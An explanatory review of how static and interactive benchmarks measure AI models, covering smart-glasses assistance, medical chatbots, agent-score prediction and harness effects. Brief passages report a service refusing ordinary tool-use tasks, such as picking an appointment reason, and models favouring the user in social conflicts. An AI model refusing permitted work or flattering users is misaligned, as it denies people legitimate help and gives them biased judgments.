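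The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two further limits of the Institute's study. The driverless cars did not use freeways during the study period, and they often travelled empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Empty cars probably don't explain the whole advantage, because Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle, including the other driver's. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. The record is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average human driver on these roads, but it can't establish the same for snowy freeways or for another company's cars.

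Kalra and Paddock's calculation also assumes a constant death rate, but a software update can change how a car behaves in every situation. Miles driven by an older version are then only indirect evidence about the new one. Waymo says that its crash record is not meant to establish whether the cars are safe enough. It makes that judgement before each release, when the new version has no long driverless record, using test results and a structured argument called a *safety case*.

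## The same tasks tested in both formats

NAVSIM and Bench2Drive test driving systems on different roads, so a system can do better on one than on the other for reasons unrelated to interaction. A cleaner experiment would keep the scenes and goals the same and change only whether the model's answers affect what happens next. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *InteractiveWorld*. They built InteractiveBench, a set of 120 household and workplace tasks, and then converted it into a static test.

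### Guiding a person through smart glasses

In InteractiveBench, the tested model acts as an assistant in a pair of smart glasses. It receives the wearer's view and speech, but it can't touch anything. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro in the main experiment, plays the wearer and turns the assistant's advice into commands such as "grab the cup". The simulator carries out each command and shows both models the result. At every turn, the assistant can stay silent, say something or declare the task done. A program then checks whether the objects are in the required places and states.

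The tasks form six families of 20:

- Guidance: lead the wearer through a procedure, such as clearing up a laboratory.
- Planning: schedule several jobs, such as cooking for guests with allergies when there is only one oven.
- Accessibility: describe the scene to a blind wearer.
- Decision: make a choice from labels, price lists or other evidence.
- Prevention: speak up before the wearer makes a mistake.
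- Finding: remember where things went and help the wearer get them back.

The simulated wearer follows instructions but may not work out the answer or repair a bad plan. The wearer completed every task with a perfect assistant and none without an assistant.

For the static version, Wang and colleagues stopped each recording just before the assistant had to respond and asked one question about it. A language model judged whether each answer agreed with a reference answer. In one Decision task, the wearer has to approve an invoice for a milk order after looking at the stock and a price sheet. In the static version, the assistant has to give the total, which is $41. In the interactive version, it has to get the wearer to put the $41 invoice on the approval desk and leave the $39 and $45 invoices where they are.

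Eight models took both tests. The table gives the percentage of the 120 tasks that each model passed.

| Model | Static | Interactive | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 61.7% | 41.7% | 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.3% | 30.8% | 28 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 58.3% | 31.7% | 27 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.5% | 30.0% | 28 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 54.2% | 33.3% | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 20.8% | 31 |
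| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.8% | 20.0% | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 28.3% | 11 |

Every model did worse in the interactive format, and the ranking changed. Claude Opus 4.8 came last in the static test, 14 tasks behind GPT-5.6 Luna, but finished 10 tasks ahead of it in the interactive one. Claude Opus 5's rise from fifth place to second means less, because only four tasks separate second place from fifth. The experiment doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so the best current scores may be higher.

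### How much of the gap comes from the questions

The interactive tasks also require more work. In Guidance and Accessibility, the static question covers only the next useful instruction. For example, one Guidance task is to prepare an area for visitors, and the correct static answer is to close an open staff locker first. To pass the interactive version, the assistant must also get the sign-in sheet, pen and badges onto the visitors' table and a spare folder into another locker. A model that knows the first step can therefore pass the static test but fail the interactive one by getting a later step wrong.

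Partial credit, the share of each interactive task's goals that the wearer achieved, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Wang and colleagues also report this share, and the next table averages the eight models' results.

| Family | What the static question asks for | Static | Interactive, whole task | Interactive, share of goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | The next instruction | 43.8% | 12.5% | 25.8% |
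| Planning | The full plan | 48.1% | 18.8% | 38.0% |
| Accessibility | The next instruction | 52.5% | 31.3% | 58.6% |
| Decision | The answer or choice | 65.0% | 60.6% | 81.0% |
| Prevention | Whether to stop the wearer, and why | 67.5% | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| Finding | Where the object is | 46.9% | 26.3% | 28.5% |
| All | | 54.0% | 29.6% | 43.3% |

With partial credit, the average gap shrinks from 24 points to 11. More than half of the gap may therefore come from requiring a whole task instead of one answer. This is only an estimate, since some of the goals may be easier than the step in the static question.

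Planning is a fairer comparison than Guidance because the static question asks for the complete plan. The models still passed less than half as many tasks when the wearer had to carry out the plan. In some of these tasks, the assistant has to change its plan because of a surprise, such as when the wearer cuts the bread and finds it mouldy.

Prevention has the largest gap, and partial credit can't reduce it because nearly all of these tasks are scored as all or nothing. In one of them, the wearer is about to put dough in the oven without cutting a cross in the top. The static question is whether the assistant should interrupt, so the model knows to consider it. In the interactive version, the assistant gets no such prompt and has to stay quiet while the wearer does things correctly, then speak before the dough goes in. The static test therefore measures whether a model can recognise a mistake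 when prompted to look for one, which is much easier than noticing the mistake unprompted.

The static scores have other weaknesses. Each model answered each question only once. By a rough calculation, chance could explain Claude Opus 4.8's drop of 11 points, but not the drops of 20 points or more in seven other models. The judge in the static test may have been too generous or too strict, while the interactive test had no such judge. The scoring also counted a question as a failure when the images didn't contain enough evidence to answer it, which lowers the static scores and makes the gap look smaller than it is.

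Claude Fable 5.1 did better interactively on Decision tasks, with 85% against 70%. The difference is three tasks out of 20, so it may be chance. Three other models scored the same in both versions, and four did worse interactively. But an interactive task can be easier in some ways. The assistant can ask the wearer to turn a package round and show the label. In the milk task, a model that calculates $42 can find that no invoice has that total and recheck its calculation.

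### Task length, first errors and human wearers

Success fell as tasks got longer. The average success rate dropped by about 43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 29 to 58) between the shortest and longest tasks in a family. Accumulating errors could explain the drop, but longer tasks also tend to involve more searching and stricter safety rules. Wang and colleagues treat the result as provisional, partly because they had to reconstruct some pass and fail labels from saved records.

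They also looked for the earliest mistake that mattered in each failed run. Depending on the model, 70.4% to 85.7% of these mistakes were errors of perception or memory, such as misreading a label or forgetting that the wearer had already moved something. Gemini 3.1 Pro made mostly perception errors, while Kimi K3 more often lost track of events.

The model can misread a scene in either format, since the static version uses images of the same scenes. But a long task gives it more chances to do so, and a mistake then affects the advice that follows. If the assistant mistakes one bottle for another in the laboratory, the wearer puts the bottle in the wrong cabinet, and the assistant may later plan with the wrong idea of what that cabinet contains.

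The simulated wearer might also have caused some of the failures. To check this, three people took over the role for 36 of the tasks in the same simulator. With Claude Fable 5.1 as the assistant, they completed 15, 16 and 15 tasks, compared with 13 for the simulated wearer. The simulated wearer and a human wearer had the same result on 84.3% of tasks on average, and two human wearers had the same result on 85.2%.

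These figures are encouraging for the simulation, though three people is a small group. The role is also narrow, since a wearer in this test only has to follow instructions and say when one is unclear. People who ask for help in ordinary life also decide what to mention and whether to believe the answer.

### Members of the public using medical chatbots

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had people make those decisions. They gave each of 1,298 adults in the UK up to two of ten written medical scenarios, such as one describing the symptoms of gallstones. Participants had to choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they considered relevant. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search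 engine or a health website.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and asked the same questions. The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model names one when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
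| The participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first loss occurred because people described their symptoms incompletely or the model misunderstood them. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message left out important information, and the participant added symptoms later in only seven of those. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant with severe stomach pains who gave no details of their severity, location or frequency. The model suggested indigestion, but the scenario was about gallstones.

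The second loss was larger. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these suggestions were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions.

The control group, who didn't use a chatbot, named a relevant condition in a little under half of their cases. Their odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of participants who used one. For the course of action, the models alone were right 56.3% of the time on average, while participants using them were right in under 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

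The scoring probably exaggerates the gap for conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, so a model that listed more conditions than the participants' average of 1.33 had more chances to be right. The gap for the course of action is much smaller, and it doesn't have this problem because every answer was one of five options.

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models playing the participants. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people did. Their results also didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard. So a simulation that worked reasonably well for people following household instructions may not work for people describing their own symptoms.

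### Later medical tests

The experiment took place in 2024, and current models are much stronger. In a later evaluation, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. But that test was static. The model had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the answer format matters, using models from early 2026. On a case of severe asthma, GPT-5.2 chose the letter for emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts. When it could answer in its own words, it recommended emergency care all 25 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose that letter in 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care all 25 times in its own words.

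Their second experiment used Ramaswamy and colleagues' own 60 cases, and this time the models did slightly better in the original format. Six models were right 81.8% of the time in that format and 78.7% when they answered a naturally worded message in free text. On the four clear emergencies, they underestimated the urgency in 17% of answers in the original format and 50% in free text. In every free-text failure, the model told the patient to see someone the same day, which was scored as "within 24 to 48 hours" and therefore as too late.

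None of these answers led to a second turn, so interaction can't explain the differences. This matters for InteractiveBench too, because changing from a written answer to a check of physical objects could by itself raise or lower scores.

Some researchers have turned exam questions into conversations in which a model has to obtain the facts the exam would have supplied. In *AgentClinic*, the tested model plays a doctor who can question a simulated patient and request measurements, up to 20 times in all, before giving a diagnosis. The cases come from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 62.1% right, GPT-4 51.6%, GPT-4o 34.2% and Llama 3 19%. When Bean and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Llama 3 MedQA questions in multiple-choice form, both models usually reached the 60% pass mark.

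The two tests used different sets of questions, and an open diagnosis is harder than choosing from a list, so interaction accounts for only part of this difference. Three human doctors averaged 54% under the same conditions as the models, which suggests the simulated consultation is hard for doctors too. GPT-4 also simulated the patient, so its lead over the newer GPT-4o is difficult to interpret.

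CRAFT-MD is another framework for turning written cases into conversations. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* reports an independent test of it on neurosurgery exam questions. Diagnostic accuracy again fell when models had to collect information through conversation, and improved when they had structured access to the clinical data.

Trained users seem to benefit much more from a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 34 medical students worked with a language model and 34 worked without one. Students with a model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. Medical students probably know which symptoms to pass on and can reject an implausible suggestion, the two steps where members of the public lost most of the information.

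A model can also do more of the work by asking the questions itself. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at one hospital in which doctors watched every conversation. They never had to stop one on the safety grounds they had set beforehand, though they corrected or supplemented up to six. The study shows that a chatbot can take histories under supervision, but it didn't test whether the chatbot does so better than other methods, such as a form or a nurse.

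### Instructions that arrive in pieces

The medical studies change several things at once, including who supplies the facts and how the answer is scored. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) isolates one change by splitting complete task instructions into pieces and giving the model one piece per turn. Someone asking for help with a room might do the same, first saying "tidy up", then "leave the desk alone", then "the books go by the bed".

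Across six kinds of task, 15 models scored 30% to 40% lower on average when the instructions arrived over several turns. Some had scored above 90% with the full instruction. The researchers also gave the models all the pieces in a single message. This did not cause a comparable drop, so the loss didn't come from losing information when they divided the instructions. InteractiveBench doesn't include this control.

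One likely explanation is that a model answers before it has all the information, fills the gaps with guesses, and then sticks to those guesses. Its early attempts remain in its input, and Sinha and colleagues' experiments with running totals showed that a model's own earlier errors can make later ones more likely. Strong models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 lost about as much performance as small ones, and extra reasoning alone didn't solve the problem. These models are more than a year old, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones.

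Taking part in a conversation can also change a model's judgement of the same evidence. In *BayesBench* (2026), models judged social conflicts either while talking to a user involved in the conflict or as outside observers given the same evidence. They favoured the user more in conversation. The largest models started out the most biased but became less so by the final turn, while smaller ones tended to stay biased.

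### Abilities that the interactive versions added

In medicine, much of the skill is in asking for the facts that a static test item supplies. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases. Models do prompt users for information in some settings. In InteractiveBench, they prompted the wearer to look around the room or turn over a package, although the models' instructions didn't require this. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' experiment, the advice in 60% of the free-text answers on the clear emergencies depended on something the patient was asked to check or report. A single-turn test can't follow up on those requests.

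Interactive tasks also require the model to remember what happened earlier. The assistant in InteractiveBench receives at most 32 images per turn, so a label it saw early on may disappear from its input. When Wang and colleagues let models keep written notes, success on Finding tasks rose from 40% to 50% for Claude Fable 5.1, from 25% to 40% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 10% to 20% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the original failures therefore came from the harness, as they did in ARC-AGI-3. But GPT-5.6 Sol's success on Accessibility tasks fell from 30% to 15% with notes.

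InteractiveBench scores nine abilities separately. Averaged over all 12 models in the full experiment, the lowest score was 38%, for speaking at the right moment, and the second lowest was 44%, for memory. In a static test, the model is always asked at the right moment, so it never has to decide when to speak.

Clear communication had the highest average score, at 74%. Wang and colleagues still consider it critical because GLM 5.3 Flash has nearly the same average ability score as Claude Fable 5.1 but communicates less clearly and completes fewer tasks. However, GLM 5.3 Flash also scores nine points lower on memory, which weakens the comparison. GPT-5.5 communicates almost as well as Fable 5.1 but completes no more tasks than GLM 5.3 Flash. The medical study gives better evidence that communication matters, since participants often failed to use relevant suggestions the model had made.

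Advice can also succeed and still waste a person's time, which the pass rate doesn't show. On the Accessibility tasks that Claude Fable 5.1 completed, the blind wearer needed 6.75 times as many actions as with a perfect assistant.

Finally, the assistant has to decide when to stop, because InteractiveBench doesn't end a run when the goal is reached. The checker scores the room as it is when the assistant declares the task done. A model fails if it declares success while the fridge is still open. It can also fail if it keeps giving instructions and has the wearer move something that was already in the right place. The analysis of first errors has no separate category for stopping at the wrong time, so it can't show how many tasks the models failed for this reason.

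## What static and interactive scores say about a model

All eight models in the smart-glasses experiment scored lower when guiding a wearer than when answering questions about the same scenes. A static test can still be useful if it overstates interactive performance. If every model had lost exactly 25 points, readers could have calculated the interactive scores from the static ones. A static test is more misleading when it ranks the models in the wrong order or doesn't measure an ability that some of them lack.

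Static tests are also much cheaper. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, estimate that running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one software repair from SWE-bench Verified costs about $1.19, compared with about a cent for one GPQA science question. If cheap questions could predict how well a model works as an agent, developers could check a new model every day instead of occasionally.

### Predicting an agent's score from 100 static items

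There is good reason to expect static and interactive scores to be related. An agent that repairs a program has to understand the fault report, plan a change, write code and check the result, and static tests measure each of these abilities separately. Shi and colleagues found that scores on their 54 benchmarks mostly rose and fell together, as if they all reflected one general ability. Three well-chosen tasks from a benchmark were usually enough to reproduce its ranking of the models, with an average rank correlation of 0.92. However, the models ranged from the tiny GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and almost any two tests will rank models similarly when some are far stronger than others.

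Song and colleagues tested the connection directly. They had scores for 14 models on four agent benchmarks and on more than 40,000 items from 19 static ones. To predict a model's agent score, they set that model aside and used the other 13:

1. For each static item, they measured how closely the models' order on that item matched their order on the agent benchmark.
2. They selected 100 items, some for this match alone and others also for how well they captured general differences between the models.
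3. They fitted a weighted sum of the item scores to the 13 known agent scores.
4. They applied the same weights to the remaining model and compared the prediction with its real score.

In simplified form, the prediction is

predicted agent score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₀*x*₁₀₀

where each *x* is the model's score on one item and each *w* is that item's weight. The table shows the results after Song and colleagues had left out each of the 14 models in turn.

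| Agent benchmark | What the agent does | Average error, in points | Rank correlation | Pairs of models ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answers questions using the web and other tools | 5.77 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs software | 2.09 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Repairs software using reports with pictures | 2.23 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | Writes tests that expose software faults | 5.12 | 0.89 | 90% |

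The predictions were off by 3.8 points on average and cost less than 1% as much as running the agents. Predicting equally well from a random sample of the agent benchmarks' own tasks cost about 100 times as much.

The error in points can make a prediction look better than it is. SWE-bench Verified has the smallest error in the table but the worst ranking. Song and colleagues also tried Lasso, a standard statistical method, and its error on this benchmark was only 2.82 points even though its ranking was almost unrelated to the real one (0.15). The models' scores are probably so close together that any guess near the average has a small error. The share of pairs ordered correctly is therefore more useful to a developer choosing between two similar models.

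The selected items also don't necessarily resemble the agent's work. SWE-bench Verified is text-only, yet 63 of the 100 items selected for it came from two visual tests, one about web pages and one made of picture puzzles. Song and colleagues explain that these items separated the leading models well, whereas most of the models could already do the coding items. A company could train a model on picture puzzles and raise its predicted score without making the model better at repairing software. Song and colleagues warn about this kind of gaming and suggest keeping the items private or changing them regularly.

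The paper also warns that the predictions may fail for a new model that differs a lot from the original 14. All four agent benchmarks used the same harness, OpenHands, and none involved a robot.

### A weaker connection in General AgentBench

Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, found much less agreement between static and agent scores. They built General AgentBench from 496 existing tasks in search, coding, reasoning and tool use, and ran ten models on it. They also gave the models three static long-text tests, because agents accumulate a lot of text as they work: LongBench v2, HELMET and MRCR. Scores on these tests correlated only weakly with agent performance. The main exception was a moderate correlation between MRCR and the reasoning tasks, which involve long documents but no tools.

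Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average on the static tests (68.8) but came sixth as an agent (32.4). Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged only 46.3 on the static tests but scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro as an agent (39.1).

To measure the correlation, Li and colleagues took each pair of models and compared the size of the gap in their static scores with the size of the gap in their agent scores, ignoring which model was ahead. This method would treat the results as agreeing even if one model led by 20 points on the static tests and the other led by 20 points as an agent. An ordinary correlation, calculated from the averages they published, is about 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.85. Leaving out Gemini 2.5 Pro raises the correlation to about 0.7. The connection may be weak, but ten models aren't enough to be sure.

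This result is compatible with PACE even if the connection really is weak. Song and colleagues searched tens of thousands of items for those that best predicted a particular agent benchmark, while Li and colleagues used three tests unchanged. Those tests also focus on long texts, which are only part of an agent's work, so they are unlikely to predict agent scores as well as items chosen for that purpose. In driving, too, a static score that penalised crashes predicted simulator results much better than the older score, which measured distance in metres.

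Selecting items this way requires agent scores from a fair number of models. For example, choosing 100 questions that predict how well a model cleans bedrooms would require bedroom-cleaning scores from about a dozen models. PACE is therefore an inexpensive way to test another model on a task that already has agent scores, but it can't predict how models will do on a task that none has tried.

A static score that predicts interactive performance well still doesn't measure the same thing. In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that static tests can measure abilities an agent needs, such as following instructions and planning, but not how it handles the results of its own actions.

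### Equal static scores, unequal agents

With a benchmark that has both kinds of task, we can look for models that score the same on one kind and differently on the other. In *SO-Arena*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 2,300 static tasks and 619 tasks set in web or tool environments. Only 282 of the 619 are fully interactive. In those, the model picks an action from a menu, a simulator carries it out, and the model sees the result before choosing again.

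Most of the models are "System One" models, which choose from a list of options without first writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Luna, which reasons first, served as a comparison. The table gives four models' scores as percentages. "27B" in a model's name means 27 billion parameters.

| Tasks | Jeva-4B | JevAny-27B | GLiDE (27B) | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard science questions | 60 | 60 | 55 | 88 |
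| Hard maths | 53 | 53 | 64 | 100 |
| Competition maths | 23 | 27 | 30 | 97 |
| Judging whether hard programs are correct | 50 | 50 | 57 | 86 |
| General knowledge and common sense | 76 | 94 | 95 | 90 |
| Hard interactive tool use | 17 | 58 | 65 | 68 |

Jeva-4B and JevAny-27B have the same scores for hard science, hard maths and judging programs, but JevAny-27B scored more than three times as high at using tools. The tool-use score covers 104 hard tasks, so chance can't explain the difference. The general knowledge score would have been a better clue to this difference. GLiDE did hardly better than guessing on four-option competition maths problems, but came within three points of GPT-6 Luna at using tools.

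The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interaction, because the tool-use tasks also differ in content from the maths and science questions. The menu of actions probably also helps GLiDE, because it never has to write a command from scratch. Broad predictions still work across all the models. Every System One model with 27 billion parameters or more scored between 55% and 67% on hard tool use, and no 4-billion-parameter model scored above 54%.

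### From ARC-AGI puzzles to ARC-AGI games

In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, the system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. This is a clear example of a mapping. ARC-AGI-3 replaced these puzzles with games that come without instructions. A difference between a model's scores on the puzzles and the games is not necessarily the effect of interaction, even though the same organisation runs all three versions.

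But several other things changed too. The example grids show the solver what a correct answer looks like, while the player of a game has to discover the goal. Memory also matters much more in a game, because it takes many turns and a grid puzzle fits into a single request. Changing only the harness shifted GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the games by nearly 30 points, although both runs were interactive.

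A cleaner experiment would use the same games for both formats. One copy of a model would explore a game and then try to win it. Another copy would receive a recording of somebody else's exploration and have to write down the winning moves. Any gap between their scores would still partly reflect skill at deciding what to explore, but it would not reflect differences between puzzles and games.

### Comparing models and comparing complete systems

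The ARC-AGI-3 scores also show why an interactive score depends on more than the model. Zhu and colleagues describe two language models that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If both used the same harness, tools and budget, the difference is evidence about the models, at least under those conditions. If each model used a harness optimised by its own developers, the scores compare two complete systems, and a better harness may explain the higher score. Zhu and colleagues liken the first case to testing an engine on a bench and the second to timing a Formula 1 car around a track, where the lap time also depends on the driver and tyres.

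People need both kinds of comparison. A company buying a finished agent needs to know which system works best, but not why. A researcher testing whether a new model is better than the old one has to keep everything else the same. ARC Prize publishes scores of both kinds.

General AgentBench gives an example of how much the set-up can matter. Li and colleagues ran 50 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, giving agents either only the tools for that kind of task or the tools for every task in the collection.

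| Model | Customer-service tools only | All tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.0 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5 | 60.0 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.0 | 54.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.0 | 48.0 |

GPT-OSS-120B was the best of these four models with the smaller set of tools and the worst with the larger one. Some models may have lost points because the extra tools distracted them. For example, about 40% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's calls on these tasks were to tools meant for other kinds of work. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, rose from 16.2% to 23.1% when it had all the tools.

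The token budget can also change which model ranks higher. In another experiment, Li and colleagues made agents keep working until their conversation reached a set length. At 64,000 tokens, DeepSeek-R1 solved 20.6% of the search tasks and Qwen3-235B solved 5.1%, but at 112,000 tokens, DeepSeek-R1 solved 12.6% and Qwen3-235B solved 20.1%.

When a model makes several attempts at a task, its score also depends on how one is chosen. Qwen3-235B made four attempts at each coding task, and at least one was correct on 40.0% of tasks, but scoring that high requires already knowing which attempt is right. Choosing by majority vote gave a correct result on only 30.3%.

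Shi and colleagues found that, on average across many benchmarks, the model matters about five times as much as the harness. Their models differed greatly in ability, while their four harnesses were all established and general-purpose. But when two models are close in ability, the set-up can easily determine which one scores higher.

Using one harness for every model makes the comparison more even, but Zhu and colleagues note that a shared harness may still suit one family of models better than another. Small technical details also affect results. For example, some harnesses repair badly formatted commands that others reject, so the same output can succeed in one and fail in another.

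Static scores depend on the set-up too. SO-Arena tests GPT-6 Luna twice, once through the ordinary interface and once through OpenAI's Decisions service, which returns a choice from a list. Li and colleagues give the same model name for both, but OpenAI doesn't disclose whether the model reasons before it answers through Decisions. Luna scored 97% on competition maths through the ordinary interface and 30% through Decisions. On hard tool use, it scored 68% and 38%. Someone who saw only the Decisions results might wrongly conclude that Luna can't do competition maths.

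### When a failure shows inability

A success is usually easier to interpret than a failure. If the checker works and the result wasn't luck, a success shows that the model can do the task in at least one set-up. A failure shows only that one combination of model and set-up didn't work, so the tester has to rule out other explanations before concluding that the model can't do the task.

A model can fail a static test question because the question is unclear, the answer key is wrong, the required format gets in the way, or the model had no chance to reason. In SO-Arena, StartLux Auto, a 4-billion-parameter model, correctly answered 50.8% of the medium and hard maths problems without reasoning and 92.5% with it. A tester can reword the question, change the order of the options and let the model think for longer. If the model still fails a clear question that contains all the necessary information,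 it probably can't answer that question unaided. It might find the answer by searching the web or running an experiment, which a static test doesn't allow.

The set-up can fail at more points in an interactive test than in a static one. Laya, a small model in SO-Arena, can read only 8,192 tokens at a time. In each of 30 web tasks, at least one request exceeded that limit, and Laya received no credit for the task. OpenAI's Decisions service refused to answer in twelve tool-use tasks, which also counted as zero. In one web task, it refused to choose the reason for a medical appointment, possibly because the page contained diagnoses and vaccination records. These zeros are fair for deciding whether to buy the service, but they don't show that the model couldn't make the choice.

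The tester should therefore start with the log. If the harness deleted a fact before the model needed it, or a filter blocked the request, the failure is weak evidence about the model's ability. If the model had the right information and enough time, the tester can change one part of the set-up at a time, such as the memory or the wording of the instructions. A large improvement, like the one on ARC-AGI-3, means the original set-up caused at least part of the failure. If the model still fails in several reasonable set-ups where other models succeed, it probably lacks an ability the task requires.

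Shi and colleagues looked for such persistent failures in 6,028 runs by three leading models, each with two harnesses. The most common problems were the same across models and harnesses: wrong facts, faulty algorithms, and changes that failed hidden tests. This suggests that the models, rather than the harnesses, caused many of the failures. However, a language model did most of the failure classification, and it agreed only moderately with human reviewers. The reviewers also noticed that one harness, Terminus-2, had no built-in step for checking and correcting work, which put models at a disadvantage on tasks that needed revision.

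A harness can also hide a model's weakness by doing part of the work. If the harness reminds a cleaning robot to look under the bed every time, a clean room doesn't show that the model would have looked there unprompted. Running the task again without the reminder would show how much the reminder contributed.

Static questions can help explain an interactive failure. Suppose the robot leaves two socks under the bed. The tester can show the model a photograph of socks under a bed and ask what still needs tidying. If the model doesn't mention the socks, it has trouble recognising them. If it does, the tester can check whether the robot's camera ever pointed under the bed. A camera that can't tilt low enough would make the task impossible for any model that relies on it. If the camera can tilt low enough but the model never pointed it there, the tester can add "check under the furniture" to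 the instructions. If the robot then finds the socks, the model can recognise and collect them but doesn't reliably search for them without being told to.
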